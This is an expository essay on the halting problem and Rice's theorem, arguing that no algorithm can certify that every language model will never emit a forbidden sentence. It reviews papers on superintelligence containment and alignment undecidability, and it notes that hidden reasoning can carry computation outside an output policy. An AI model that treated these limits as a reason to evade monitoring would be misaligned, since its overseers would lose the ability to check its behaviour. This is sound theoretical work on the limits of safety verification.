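# The halting problem and the guarantee that a language model will never produce a given output

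## The halting problem and the loop that runs a language model

The halting problem is the question of whether a given computer program, started on a given input, ever stops. The answer is obvious for many programs, but no single algorithm gives the right answer for all of them, a result that grew out of Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. A language model running on a computer is also a program, and the people who deploy one have a similar question about whether it will ever write a sentence it is never supposed to write.

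*The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023), an essay in the newsletter Noetic Engines, uses the halting problem to show that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every language model and prompt, whether the model will ever produce a sentence advocating violence. The essay describes a model that narrates an arbitrary computation step by step and advocates violence only if the computation halts. A correct answer for that model would also settle whether the computation halts, which no algorithm can do in every case. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar claim about arbitrary AI models, using Rice's theorem, a broader result about the behaviour of programs.

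The essay calls its conclusion "a mathematical fact". How much that fact matters for a model that a company runs depends on what "any", "ever" and "language model" mean, so these terms need exact definitions. A certifier here is an algorithm that takes a model and a prompt and determines whether the model will never emit a forbidden sentence, meaning one of a kind ruled out in advance.

### Turing machines

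Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, described an imaginary machine meant to capture precisely what a person can calculate by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. The machine has an unlimited tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite alphabet. At any moment it scans one square and is in one of a finite number of states. The state and the scanned symbol together determine what it does next. It may write or erase a symbol, shift one square left or right, and change state.

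Turing's first example is a machine with four states that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on without end. In the first state, the machine prints a 0 and moves right. In the second, it only moves right, which leaves a blank square for rough work. In the third, it prints a 1 and moves right, and in the fourth, it moves right again and returns to the first state.

Turing argued that machines this simple can carry out any calculation a person can do by following rules. Computer scientists now generally take "algorithm" to mean a procedure that some Turing machine can carry out. Ordinary programming languages, given unlimited memory, can compute exactly the same things, so a theorem about Turing machines also applies to programs.

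A machine's rules form a finite table, so a string of symbols can encode them, and that string can go on another machine's tape. Turing used this to design a universal machine, which takes the description of any machine and reproduces its output. A program can therefore take another program, or even its own text, as input. The proof below relies on this.

### Why nobody can just run it and see

In modern textbooks, a Turing machine has a halting state, in which it stops. The halting problem is to determine, from a description of a machine and an input, whether the machine ever reaches this state when started on that input.

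Erickson (2014) explains in the lecture notes *Undecidability* that the obvious method of running the machine and watching it can show that the machine halts, but not that it runs forever. However long the watcher waits, a run that will eventually halt looks the same as an endless one.

An observer who keeps records can detect some endless runs, because a machine that returns to exactly the same state, tape contents and position as before will repeat the same cycle forever. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that the hard cases are machines that run forever without repeating themselves. One example is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and halts when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It never revisits an earlier configuration, because the numbers keep growing. It halts if and only if Goldbach's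 conjecture, a number theory problem from 1742, is false. An algorithm for the halting problem would settle that conjecture, along with any other that a program could refute by finding a single counterexample.

This makes such an algorithm sound implausible, and a short proof shows that it can't exist. Suppose that an algorithm H decides halting, meaning that for any program and any input, H finishes in finite time and correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever". We can then use H to build a program D that takes a program p as input and does the following.

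1. Ask H whether p halts when its input is p's own text.
2. If H answers "halts", go into an endless loop.
3. If H answers "runs forever", halt immediately.

We now run D on its own text. If D halts, it does so at step 3, so H wrongly output that D runs forever on this input. If D runs forever, it is stuck at step 2, so H wrongly output that D halts. H is wrong in both cases, so it does not decide halting. The argument does not depend on how H works inside, so it rules out every candidate.

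Undecidability means that no single algorithm can correctly answer every question in an infinite family. The program D is built to defeat one particular H, and a different algorithm might classify that D correctly but fail on some other program. The theorem does not identify a program whose behaviour can never be known. One fixed program on one fixed input either halts or runs forever, so either the trivial algorithm that always answers "halts" or the one that always answers "runs forever" is correct for that case, even if nobody knows which.

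The 2023 essay credits the result to Turing, as most textbooks do. Hamkins and Nenu checked the 1936 paper and found that the word "halt" does not occur in it. Turing's machines run forever by design, printing the digits of a number. The self-referential argument appears in a 1952 textbook by the logician Stephen Kleene, and the phrase "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Turing did prove that no machine can determine, for an arbitrary machine, whether it ever prints a given symbol. This older theorem is arguably a better fit for language models, because the worry is also that a model will produce a certain output, whether or not the program stops afterwards.

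### Decidable questions, semi-decidable questions and reductions

A yes-no question is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly on every instance in finite time. For example, whether a number is prime is decidable. A question is semi-decidable if some algorithm confirms every "yes" in finite time but may run forever when the answer is "no". Whether a program halts is semi-decidable, because if it does halt, running it will confirm this in finite time.

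The opposite question, whether a program runs forever, is not even semi-decidable. Erickson explains why with a general argument. If one algorithm could confirm every "yes" answer to a question and another could confirm every "no", a programmer could decide the question by alternating steps of the two until one finished. For halting, the first algorithm exists but the question is undecidable, so the second cannot exist. This limit matters for a certifier because it has to confirm that something will never happen, not that it eventually will.

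Once one question is known to be undecidable, others can be proved undecidable by reduction, without constructing a new paradox. A reduction is a computable translation of each instance of the known problem into an instance of the new one that has the same answer. *The Halting Problem*, an explainer, gives the example of whether a program will ever print a 5.

The halting problem reduces to the question of whether a program ever prints a 5. Given any program and input, we can edit the program so that it prints some other symbol wherever the original would print a 5, and prints a 5 immediately before any point at which the original would halt. The edited program prints a 5 if and only if the original halts. An algorithm for the 5 question could therefore be used to decide halting, and since no algorithm decides halting, none decides the 5 question either.

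The translation is a mechanical change to a finite text. It doesn't require running the program, so it finishes even when the program itself would run forever. The argument would be circular if the translator first had to find out whether the program halts. A proof that a new problem is undecidable must translate the old undecidable problem into the new one. Translating the new problem into halting would show only that the new problem is no harder than halting, and it could still be very easy.

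In this example, the translation works both ways. We can turn the question of whether the program ever prints a 5 into a halting question by editing the program to halt as soon as it prints a 5 and to loop forever wherever it would have halted without printing one. Hamkins and Nenu call printing and halting "close variants, almost identical" for this reason.

### From next-token probabilities to a running program

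A language model, strictly speaking, is a function rather than a writer. Its input is a piece of text. Its output is a probability for each possible next token, where a token is a word or fragment of a word from a fixed, finite vocabulary. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, add one special symbol to the vocabulary, an end token that marks the text as complete. Under their definition the probability of a finite text with tokens y₁ to y_T is

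p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · … · p(y_T | y₁ … y_T₋₁) · p(end | y₁ … y_T),

that is, the probability of each token given everything before it, multiplied together, and then the probability that the text stops there.

To get sentences out of this function, a programmer wraps it in a loop:

1. Run the network on the text so far to get the probabilities.
2. Choose a token.
3. If it is the end token, stop.
4. Otherwise append it to the text, stop if the text has reached a length limit, and go back to step 1.

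In practice the network reads only a limited stretch of the most recent text, its context window. With greedy decoding, step 2 takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same text. With sampling, step 2 draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can give many texts.

The halting question arises because a language model runs in a loop. A single pass through a standard network always finishes, because it is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations whose number is determined by the size of the network and the length of the input. The loop repeats these passes until an end token appears, and without a length limit, nothing in the definition of a language model guarantees that one ever will.

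Cotterell and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose only tokens, apart from the end token, are H and T, for heads and tails. The first token is H or T with probability ½ each. After an H, the next token is H with probability 1. After a T, it is T or the end token with probability ½ each. The probability that the text ends after exactly one T is ¼, after two it is ⅛, and so on, which adds up to ½. With the remaining probability of ½, the model produces H forever and the loop never stops, even though every next-token distribution is valid.

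Anyone can predict the output of a model that simple from its rules, but there may be no such shortcut for a model whose next token depends in a complicated way on everything it has written so far. With a fixed prompt and greedy decoding, a checker can decide whether the forbidden sentence appears in the first N tokens, for any number N, by running the loop N times, though this may take a lot of computation. If the question is whether the sentence will ever appear, the checker is like someone watching a Turing machine to see whether it halts. It can confirm that the sentence has appeared, but the sentence's absence so far doesn't show that it will never appear. A length limit makes the question decidable again because the checker only has to run the loop up to that limit.

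### What "oracle" means

The 2023 essay calls its hypothetical checker an "alignment oracle" and concludes that it "cannot exist". Readers who know the word from computability theory may find this odd, because theorists there assume an oracle exists when no algorithm can solve a problem. Turing introduced the idea in 1939, in a passage reproduced in *Hypercomputation* (2012). He imagined an unspecified means of solving certain mathematical problems and declined to describe its nature "apart from saying that it cannot be a machine".

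Such an oracle lets us study what else would be computable if we had the answers to some uncomputable question. A Turing machine with an oracle for halting can decide whether a given ordinary Turing machine halts. It can't do the same for machines with that oracle, because the contradiction with D arises again when D can use the oracle too.

An alignment oracle in this technical sense is well defined. With greedy decoding, every pairing of a model and a prompt either eventually produces a forbidden sentence or never does, so the complete table of correct answers exists as a mathematical object, just as the table of which programs halt does. The essay's argument rules out an algorithm that computes every entry in the table, that is, a certifier that is right about every model. Better engineering can't remove this limit, because a cleverer program is still an algorithm, and so is a second neural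 network trained to inspect the first, provided it runs on a computer.

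## The reduction, step by step

A programmer can edit any program so that it prints a 5 if and only if the original would have halted. The same trick works with a language model in place of the program and a sentence in place of the 5. Mark Daley, who writes the newsletter *Noetic Engines*, used it in mid-2023 in *The hard problem of hard alignment*. He first narrowed the alignment problem to the seemingly manageable task of guaranteeing that a large language model will never output a sentence advocating violence. His argument goes as follows.

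1. Suppose that an alignment oracle O exists. It takes a language model and an input sequence and correctly reports whether the model, given that input, will ever output a sentence advocating violence.
2. Take any Turing machine T and any input x.
3. Design a language model that simulates T on x. For every step of T, the model generates one harmless sentence describing T's state. If T halts, the model generates a sentence advocating violence.
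4. Query O with this model and an empty input sequence.
5. If O reports that the model can advocate violence, T halts on x. If O reports that it never will, T runs forever on x.

O would therefore solve the halting problem, so O cannot exist. Daley also concludes that preventing such sentences is impossible, which is a stronger claim than the one he proves.

### A language model that runs a Turing machine

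Daley calls the third step nontrivial if done by modifying an existing model, though he cites work on models with added memory that can simulate Turing machines. For the proof he needs only a "fairly trivial" model, and he leaves its construction, which takes a few lines, to the reader.

We choose one forbidden sentence, F, and a harmless template for a status sentence that describes a single step of a Turing machine. The script for a machine T and input x is the text we want the model to write. It has one status sentence for each step T takes on x, followed by F if T halts. The model for T and x, L(T,x), has to work out each token from the text so far. Given any text, it does the following:

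1. Simulate T on x from the beginning and write out the script, until the script is longer than the given text or has ended with F.
2. If the given text matches the beginning of the script and the script continues beyond it, give the script's next token probability 1.
3. Otherwise, give the end token probability 1.

The simulation always stops, even if T runs forever, because every simulated step lengthens the script and the function only needs the script to extend one token past the given text. Every text therefore gets a valid set of next-token probabilities, which is all the definition of a language model requires. Running L(T,x) in the usual loop with an empty prompt writes out the script one token at a time.

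Nobody trained this model, and it can't hold a conversation, so a developer could reasonably object that a certifier only needs to be right about networks that people train. The reply depends on whether those networks can simulate Turing machines too. Theorists have an answer for recurrent networks, an older design that carries an internal state from each token to the next. Cotterell and colleagues describe 2018 work by Chen and others that encodes the halting problem in questions about recurrent language models with rational weights. In general, no algorithm can determine whether two of these networks define the same language model, or find the text that one of them gives the highest probability.

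### A machine that halts after six steps

Take a Turing machine with two states, A and B, and a tape on which every square holds 0 or 1, with 0 as the blank. It has four rules:

- A0→1RB
- A1→1LB
- B0→1LA
- B1→1R-halt

The rule A0→1RB means that in state A, on reading 0, the machine writes 1, moves one square right and enters state B. An L means a move to the left. The machine starts in state A on square 0 of a blank tape, with negative numbers for the squares to the left. The model built from it writes these seven sentences:

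1. The machine reads 0 on square 0, writes 1, moves right to square 1 and enters state B.
2. The machine reads 0 on square 1, writes 1, moves left to square 0 and enters state A.
3. The machine reads 1 on square 0, writes 1, moves left to square −1 and enters state B.
4. The machine reads 0 on square −1, writes 1, moves left to square −2 and enters state A.
5. The machine reads 0 on square −2, writes 1, moves right to square −1 and enters state B.
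6. The machine reads 1 on square −1, writes 1, moves right to square 0 and halts.
7. People should settle their arguments with their fists.

The last sentence is F, which mildly advocates violence. It appears because the machine halted at the sixth step, leaving four 1s on the tape.

Now change the last rule to B1→1RA, so that the machine enters state A where it used to halt. The first five sentences stay the same. The model then continues:

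6. The machine reads 1 on square −1, writes 1, moves right to square 0 and enters state A.
7. The machine reads 1 on square 0, writes 1, moves left to square −1 and enters state B.

After the seventh step, the machine is in state B on square −1, with 1s on squares −2 to 1 and blanks everywhere else. It was in the same configuration after the fifth step. The sixth and seventh sentences therefore repeat forever, and the model never writes F. A certifier that recorded configurations would detect the repetition and could correctly certify this model.

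Two-state machines are simple enough to check completely. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) defines the busy beaver number BB(n) as the largest number of steps that any halting machine with n states and two symbols takes when it starts on a blank tape. BB(2) is 6, so the halting machine above runs as long as any halting two-state machine can. A certifier for models built from two-state machines on a blank tape could read the first seven sentences and approve every model that had not yet written F. For five-state machines, the limit is 47,176,870 steps. That was the record in 2021, and *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) proved that no halting five-state machine runs longer.

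Such a limit exists for every number of states, but no algorithm can compute it from the number of states, because such an algorithm could be used to decide halting by running each machine up to its limit. The undecidability proof therefore needs machines of every size, and a certifier that handles every small machine correctly does not contradict it.

### The proof in both directions

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) states reductions in terms of sets and a computable function f, and Daley's argument fits that form.

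Let HALT be the set of pairs (T, x) such that T halts on x. Let EMIT be the set of pairs (L, p) such that the model L, running on the prompt p with greedy decoding and no length limit, eventually writes a forbidden sentence. The function f turns (T, x) into the model L(T,x) with an empty prompt. The claim to prove is

(T, x) ∈ HALT if and only if (L(T,x), empty prompt) ∈ EMIT.

Suppose T halts on x after n steps. The script is then n status sentences followed by F. This text is finite, and the model writes it token by token, so it reaches F after finitely many passes through the loop.

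Suppose instead that T runs forever on x. The script is then an endless series of status sentences and never includes F. None of the status sentences is forbidden, so the model never emits a forbidden sentence.

Now suppose a perfect certifier C exists. For every model and every prompt, C finishes and correctly outputs "emits" or "never emits". We can use C to build an algorithm for the halting problem. Given T and x, the algorithm does the following.

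1. Write the program for L(T,x).
2. Run C on that program with an empty prompt.
3. If C outputs "emits", output "halts". If C outputs "never emits", output "runs forever".

By the equivalence above, this algorithm would be right about every machine and every input. No such algorithm exists, so C doesn't exist either.

The algorithm pastes T's rules and the input x into a fixed template and passes the resulting program to C, without running T or the model.

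There is also a proof that doesn't use the halting problem. Hamkins and Nenu give a short self-referential argument about programs that print a given symbol, and the same argument works for sentences. Given any certifier C that always answers, a programmer can write a model M that treats its prompt as the text of another model. M runs C to find out whether that model would emit the forbidden sentence F when prompted with its own text. If C outputs "never emits", M writes F and stops. If C outputs "emits", M stops without writing anything.

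If M is prompted with its own text, C is wrong about M whichever answer it gives. This version of the proof produces a specific model and prompt on which a specific certifier fails. M writes at most one sentence, and anyone could learn the right answer by running it.

### What the proof uses

The halting proof relies on these assumptions:

1. A program can translate T and x into L(T,x) without knowing whether T halts.
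2. The status sentences are never forbidden.
3. The model simulates T exactly.
4. The model has unlimited memory.
5. The model's output is deterministic.
6. The certifier accepts every model, always answers and is always right.

Filling in a template meets the requirement on the translation. The rest need more care.

The model must not violate the policy if T runs forever, so its status sentences have to be harmless. If a policy banned the digit 1, the model in the example would violate it in its first sentence whether or not T halted, so its output would not indicate whether T halts. A programmer could get around that ban by writing "a stroke" instead of "1". Erickson's general rule of thumb is that if a machine can simulate an arbitrary Turing machine while avoiding some behaviour, then no algorithm can decide whether machines show that behaviour.

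He gives two examples that look alike, but only one is decidable. No algorithm can decide whether a machine ever moves left three times in a row. A programmer can add a step right and a step back after every move, so that the machine can compute anything without three consecutive left moves, and then have it make three only at the end.

Whether a machine ever moves left, however, is decidable. A machine that only moves right passes the end of its input and then reads only blanks. Once it has read more blanks than it has states, it must have repeated a state, so it will keep moving right forever. A machine that can't move left is too limited to simulate other machines. Similarly, the reduction would fail for a policy that banned so much that the remaining sentences could not describe a computation.

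The model must simulate the machine exactly, because a single error can reverse the answer. The two machines above differ in one of their four rules and behave identically for the first five steps. A model that misapplied that rule at the sixth step would write F for the machine that runs forever, or fail to write F for the machine that halts. A certifier that was right about the faulty model's output would then give the wrong answer about whether the machine halts.

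L(T,x) needs unlimited memory because T may use any amount of tape. It also compares its script with all the text so far, which grows without limit if T runs forever. If the model had only a fixed amount of memory, it would eventually halt or repeat itself, as the modified two-state machine does, and a certifier could run it until it did either.

L(T,x) is deterministic, as required, because it gives one token probability 1 at every point. If other tokens had even a small probability, the model might write F while T was still running, so F's appearance would no longer show that T had halted.

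The requirements on the certifier matter just as much, because weaker certifiers are easy to build. A certifier that runs the model and reports F if it appears is never wrong, but it may never answer for a safe model. A certifier that outputs "emits" for every model always answers and never approves an unsafe model, but it rejects every safe one.

### A model that would settle Goldbach's conjecture

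The modified two-state machine was easy to certify because it repeats itself. A harder case is a model that writes out a search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. It writes 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5, and so on. It writes F if it reaches an even number that is not the sum of two primes.

Suppose a certifier outputs "never emits" for this model, and mathematicians have proved that the certifier is always right. That output and their proof would together prove the conjecture, which *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* lists as open.

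The machine behind such a model can be small. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) presents one with 4,888 states, produced by a general-purpose compiler, and mentions much smaller ones that readers of a preprint built by hand. A version with 25 states now exists, and Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, has checked a formal proof of its construction. Anyone who knew BB(25) could in principle settle the conjecture by running this machine for one step more than that number, because if it hadn't halted by then, it never would.

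The Riemann hypothesis, another open problem about primes, yields a similar model. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* mentions a machine with 5,372 states that halts if and only if the hypothesis is false.

The Goldbach model does not by itself prove that certification is impossible, because someone may prove the conjecture, and a developer could then certify the model. It does show how much mathematics one verdict can require, even for a model whose program fits on a page.

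### Why emission and non-emission differ

If the Goldbach model outputs F, we know that it is unsafe, but running it can never show that it is safe. As *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) puts it, "no amount of waiting can confirm non-halting".

Emission is semi-decidable if some algorithm recognises forbidden sentences. Amer and colleagues show that no algorithm can list all the false statements of arithmetic and nothing else, so if those were the forbidden sentences, no algorithm could confirm every violation.

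If the sentences are recognisable, "never emits" is not even semi-decidable, for the same reason that "runs forever" is not. Amer and colleagues prove the matching result for programs that perform actions, such as sending commands to a device or calling an operating system. They show that an algorithm can list all the programs that perform a harmful action on a given input, but that no algorithm can list all the safe ones.

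This limit is stronger than undecidability because it also applies to a certifier that may run forever. A certifier that eventually approved every safe model and ran forever on every unsafe one would be a semi-decision procedure for safety, which cannot exist. Any certifier that never approves an unsafe model must therefore fail to approve some safe model, no matter how long it runs.

The same asymmetry applies to mathematical proofs of safety. When a model emits a forbidden sentence, the run up to that point is a finite record that anyone can check. Hamkins and Nenu note that Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that a program prints a given symbol whenever the program does print it. But no set of axioms can prove that every safe model is safe, provided that its theorems are true and a computer can list its proofs. If one could, a computer could go through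 the proofs one by one and eventually confirm each safe model, which no algorithm can do.

*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* describes a machine for which the standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, can't settle whether it halts. The machine must run forever, because if it halted, its run would be a finite calculation that the axioms could verify. The language model built from this machine therefore never writes F, but the axioms can't prove that it never will.

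### Three versions of the question

Daley's argument varies the model and keeps the prompt empty, so the certifier must determine what each model writes unprompted. People who deploy language models more often keep one model and vary the prompts, or want a guarantee that covers every prompt.

The version with one model and many prompts uses a universal model U, which reads the description of T and x in its prompt and then writes the script for them. U emits a forbidden sentence on that prompt if and only if T halts on x. Therefore no algorithm, even one tailored to U with complete knowledge of it, can tell for every prompt whether U will emit a forbidden sentence. Similarly, Hamkins and Nenu point out that Martin Davis's 1958 book defined a separate halting problem for each machine. For a universal machine, that problem is exactly as hard as the one that covers all machines.

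Many models are not universal, and the question about their prompts may be easy to answer. The prompts must also be able to grow without limit. If there were only finitely many, a finite table could hold all the correct answers, and looking them up would be an algorithm, even if nobody knew how to fill in the table.

In the version with many models and all prompts, the certifier takes a model and must decide whether any prompt would make it emit a forbidden sentence. Developers would usually like to promise that their model stays safe whatever the user types. Erickson treats the textbook counterpart, whether a machine halts on any input, by building a machine that ignores its input and works on x instead. L(T,x) works here without changes. It continues its script if the prompt matches the script's beginning, and otherwise stops immediately. It therefore emits F on some prompt if and only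 if T halts on x, so this version is undecidable too.

When there are infinitely many prompts, an observer who tries to finish one before starting the next may never get past the first. To confirm a violation, the observer can instead rotate through the prompts, as Amer and colleagues do for program inputs. The observer runs the first prompt for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on. If any prompt leads to a forbidden sentence, the observer will eventually see it. Whether some prompt produces a forbidden sentence is therefore semi-decidable, but whether all prompts are safe is not.

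A proof in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) uses a fixed generator with no prompt and varies the sentence instead. The generator reads random symbols until it reaches an end marker. If the symbols describe a machine and an input for it, the generator runs the machine on that input and, if it halts, outputs the description followed by a 1. An algorithm that could tell which strings this generator can output would solve the halting problem.

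A company with a single finished model asks whether any prompt can make that model produce a forbidden sentence. This question has one fixed answer, so the theorem doesn't rule out answering it, although it may be as hard as settling Goldbach's conjecture. The question is easy for the universal model U, which emits a forbidden sentence when prompted with the description of the two-state machine that halts after six steps.

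## Why the kind of sentence does not matter

Daley chose sentences advocating violence as his example, but L(T,x) uses F only as text to write at the end of the script. A programmer could set F to a slur, a customer's password or the string "blue elephant" and change nothing else. The model would still write F if and only if T halts. A certifier for slurs, for leaked passwords or for that one string would therefore also solve the halting problem.

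Any text editor can find "blue elephant" in a finished text, but no algorithm can predict, for every model, whether the model will ever write it. People disagree about what counts as advocating violence, but a more precise definition wouldn't make such a prediction possible for that kind of sentence either.

The proof requires at least one forbidden sentence, because without one every model would be safe. As before, none of the status sentences can be forbidden.

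### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable.

A property is semantic if it depends only on the result a program returns for each input, counting "never returns anything" as a possible result. Two programs that agree on every input therefore either both have the property or both lack it. Returning 0 on every input is a semantic property, but having more than a hundred lines of text is not, and anyone can decide that by counting. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

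To prove the theorem, take any non-trivial semantic property P, and suppose that a program that loops forever on every input lacks P. (If it has P, we can run the same argument for the property of lacking P, which is decidable exactly when P is.) Some other program, q, has P. Given a machine T and an input x, we write a new program that does the following with its own input y:

1. Simulate T on x and ignore the result.
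2. Run q on y and return whatever q returns.

If T halts on x, the new program reaches step 2 on every input and returns the same results as q, so it has P. If T runs forever on x, the new program never gets past step 1 and returns nothing on any input, so it lacks P. An algorithm that decided P would therefore solve the halting problem.

### Judging a program by what it does along the way

"Eventually writes F" is a semantic property under the definition in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), which covers any property of a program's overall behaviour or output. This definition is broader than the one in the textbook version of Rice's theorem. The paper gives "Does this program ever output the letter X?" as an example of a question that the theorem shows to be undecidable.

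A program that writes X and then loops forever returns no result on any input, and neither does one that loops forever without writing anything. Every semantic property, in the textbook sense, therefore holds for both programs or for neither. Writing X isn't such a property, because only the first program does it. Whether a program ever writes X is still undecidable, but this follows from Turing's theorem about printing a given symbol, not from Rice's theorem as textbooks state it. This matters for language models because a model without a length limit may write F in its third sentence and then never stop.

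Amer and colleagues fix the problem by judging programs on their actions instead of their results. Their machines have work tapes for private calculation and a separate action tape. On the action tape, a machine can only write and move right, so it can't change what it has written. Each symbol it writes there is an action. A program's trace on an input is the sequence of actions it performs, which may be infinite.

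A policy is behavioural if it judges programs only by their traces. Every behavioural policy that forbids some programs and permits others is undecidable, by a version of Rice's theorem.

The proof follows Rice's, but replaces the program that loops forever with silent programs, which perform no action on any input. Suppose that the policy permits silent programs, and let q be a program it forbids. A new program simulates machine T on input x using only its work tapes, and if the simulation ends, it performs the actions that q would perform. If T halts, the new program has the same traces as q, so the policy forbids it. If T runs forever, the new program is silent, so the policy permits it. If the policy forbids silent programs, the same argument works with a permitted q.

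If writing a token counts as an action, "eventually writes F" is a behavioural policy whether or not the program stops afterwards. Daley's result then follows from Amer and colleagues' corollary about harmful actions, both for one fixed prompt and for the question of whether any prompt leads to F. Their theorem also covers policies about the order and combination of actions, such as a ban on revealing an account balance before asking for identification.

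The theorem applies to requirements as well as bans. If a program is required to eventually display a warning, running it can confirm that it complies, but no algorithm can confirm every violation. The reverse is true of a ban on an output. The theorem does not cover rules with time limits. Whether a program writes F within its first thousand steps depends on its speed as well as its trace, and this question is decidable.

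### When the model's notes are also its output

Amer and colleagues need a program that can calculate without producing output. A language model, as defined so far, has no private tape. Only the text carries over from one pass to the next, so any information about T that the model needs later has to appear in its output, where the policy applies to it.

If the policy forbids all text, the reduction fails, because L(T,x) violates the policy with its first status sentence whether or not T halts. The question is then easy to decide for any given prompt. The certifier runs a single pass and checks whether the model outputs the end token, since any other token breaks the rule. A policy that permits only a finite list of approved replies is also decidable. The certifier runs the model until it either stops or departs from every reply on the list, and one of these must happen within the length of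 the longest reply.

The problem becomes undecidable again even if the policy permits very little text. L(T,x) simulates T from the beginning in every pass, so it needs the text only to count T's steps. If the policy allows "All is well." any number of times, the model can write that sentence once for each step of T, and then write F if T halts.

A network that does only a limited amount of work in each pass can't redo the whole computation every time, so it has to store the computation's state in its text. One repeated sentence can store only a count. Two different sentences are enough, because they can serve as the digits 0 and 1, and binary code can describe any computation.

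The two-state machine that halts after six steps shows how this works. It has four rules, so two sentences can identify the rule it applies at each step. Let "Yes. Yes." stand for rule A0, "Yes. No." for A1, "No. Yes." for B0 and "No. No." for B1. The model then writes:

> Yes. Yes. No. Yes. Yes. No. No. Yes. Yes. Yes. No. No. People should settle their arguments with their fists.

Anyone who knows the code and the rules can work out from these twelve short sentences what was on the tape after every step. A network that can't do this could instead write out the whole tape in the same code after each step, which takes more text but no larger vocabulary.

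The reduction requires the policy to permit combinations of sentences as well as the individual sentences. A policy that judged whole passages could forbid every sequence of "Yes." and "No." that encoded a run of some machine. The programmer would then need a different code, and the reduction would fail only if no suitable code were left. A policy for a chatbot that people want to talk to permits far more than two sentences, so this exception mostly covers systems that choose from a list of stock answers.

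Even a ban on all output is undecidable if the certifier has to cover every prompt. A programmer can write a model that treats the length of its prompt as a time limit. It simulates T on x for that many steps, writes one word if T has halted by then, and otherwise stops without writing anything. This model writes a word on some prompt if and only if T halts on x. The prompt gives the model room to compute, and it doesn't count as output because the user wrote it.

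Hidden reasoning has a similar effect. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide some or all of it from the user. If the policy covers only the visible answer, the hidden text can serve as the work tapes, provided it has no length limit. The model simulates T there and writes a visible word only if T halts. Whether the model obeys a ban on all visible text is then undecidable, even for a single prompt. If the policy covers the reasoning too, the model again needs permitted sentences to compute with.

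### Harm, alignment and convergence

Reductions of this kind are older than language models. Amer and colleagues trace one to Fred Cohen, who showed in the 1980s that no algorithm can decide whether a program is a computer virus. Several papers about AI have since applied similar reductions to things worse than viruses.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2021) reduces the halting problem to the question of whether a program will harm humans. Its program HaltHarm runs a machine T on an input x and then runs a routine that harms humans. HaltHarm harms someone if and only if T halts on x, so no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether running the program will do harm. Instead of using harmless status sentences, the paper assumes that running T harms nobody, because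 a Turing machine is isolated from the outside world.

The paper defines a containment procedure as one that stops any program that would harm humans and lets every other program run. Such a procedure would have to determine correctly, for every program, whether it would cause harm, so it can't exist either. This result depends on the requirement to let harmless programs run, because a procedure that never runs anything prevents all harm.

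*On Controllability of AI* (2020) accepts that the proof works, "but only for arbitrary programs". Alfonseca and colleagues try to extend the result from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that it can simulate every Turing machine and that its input can be as complex as the state of the world. Such a superintelligence is like the universal model U, so its behaviour may still be easy to predict on many inputs.

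HaltHarm is mathematically the same as the program that prints a 5 just before it halts, except that its last step is harmful. What is new is applying this construction to proposals for confining a superintelligence. The paper also mentions Rice's theorem, but applies it to "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine, leaving out the word "semantic". That version is false, because having more than ten states is a non-trivial property that anyone can check. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, treats the undecidability of harmful properties as a corollary of Rice's theorem, which seems the right classification.

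Melo and colleagues apply the same theorem to inner alignment, the question of whether a model pursues the objective its developers gave it. They assume that the developers have already successfully stated the objective as a computable judge function, which takes an input and an output and returns true or false. They then ask whether the function returns true for the model's output on every input.

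The proof that no algorithm can answer this question for every model is a reduction from the halting problem. It constructs a model that simulates a machine and has the property in question only if the machine halts. This assumes that a model that never returns an output is misaligned. A developer might instead call it aligned, since it never returns anything the judge would reject. The constructed model must then return a rejected output when the machine halts, and the question is still undecidable.

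This is the textbook form of Rice's theorem because the judge is applied to finished outputs. It therefore doesn't directly cover a model that writes F and then never halts. Melo and colleagues write that the formal proof could be reduced to a restatement of Rice's theorem, and in the 2024 preprint they describe their article as one that "rephrases established theorems in the light of AI". Their contribution is a proposal to use components with proven properties to build models that always halt.

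Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, from Hector Zenil's group, make a much stronger claim in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026). They say they have proved mathematically that misalignment is inevitable, because it is undecidable whether AI agents can be controlled and whether their behaviour converges. An earlier preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), gives a reduction from halting to convergence, using an agent that simulates a machine on some input. If the machine halts, the agent's outputs settle on a constant value, and if it doesn't, they keep changing. An algorithm that could tell whether an arbitrary agent's outputs settle would therefore decide halting.

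That reduction works, and a small change to it proves more. Suppose the agent instead repeats one output while the machine runs and starts alternating between two outputs if the machine halts. Its outputs then converge if and only if the machine runs forever. Together, this agent and the original one show that neither convergence nor divergence is semi-decidable. The preprint treats convergence as equivalent to halting, but convergence is a harder problem because halting is semi-decidable.

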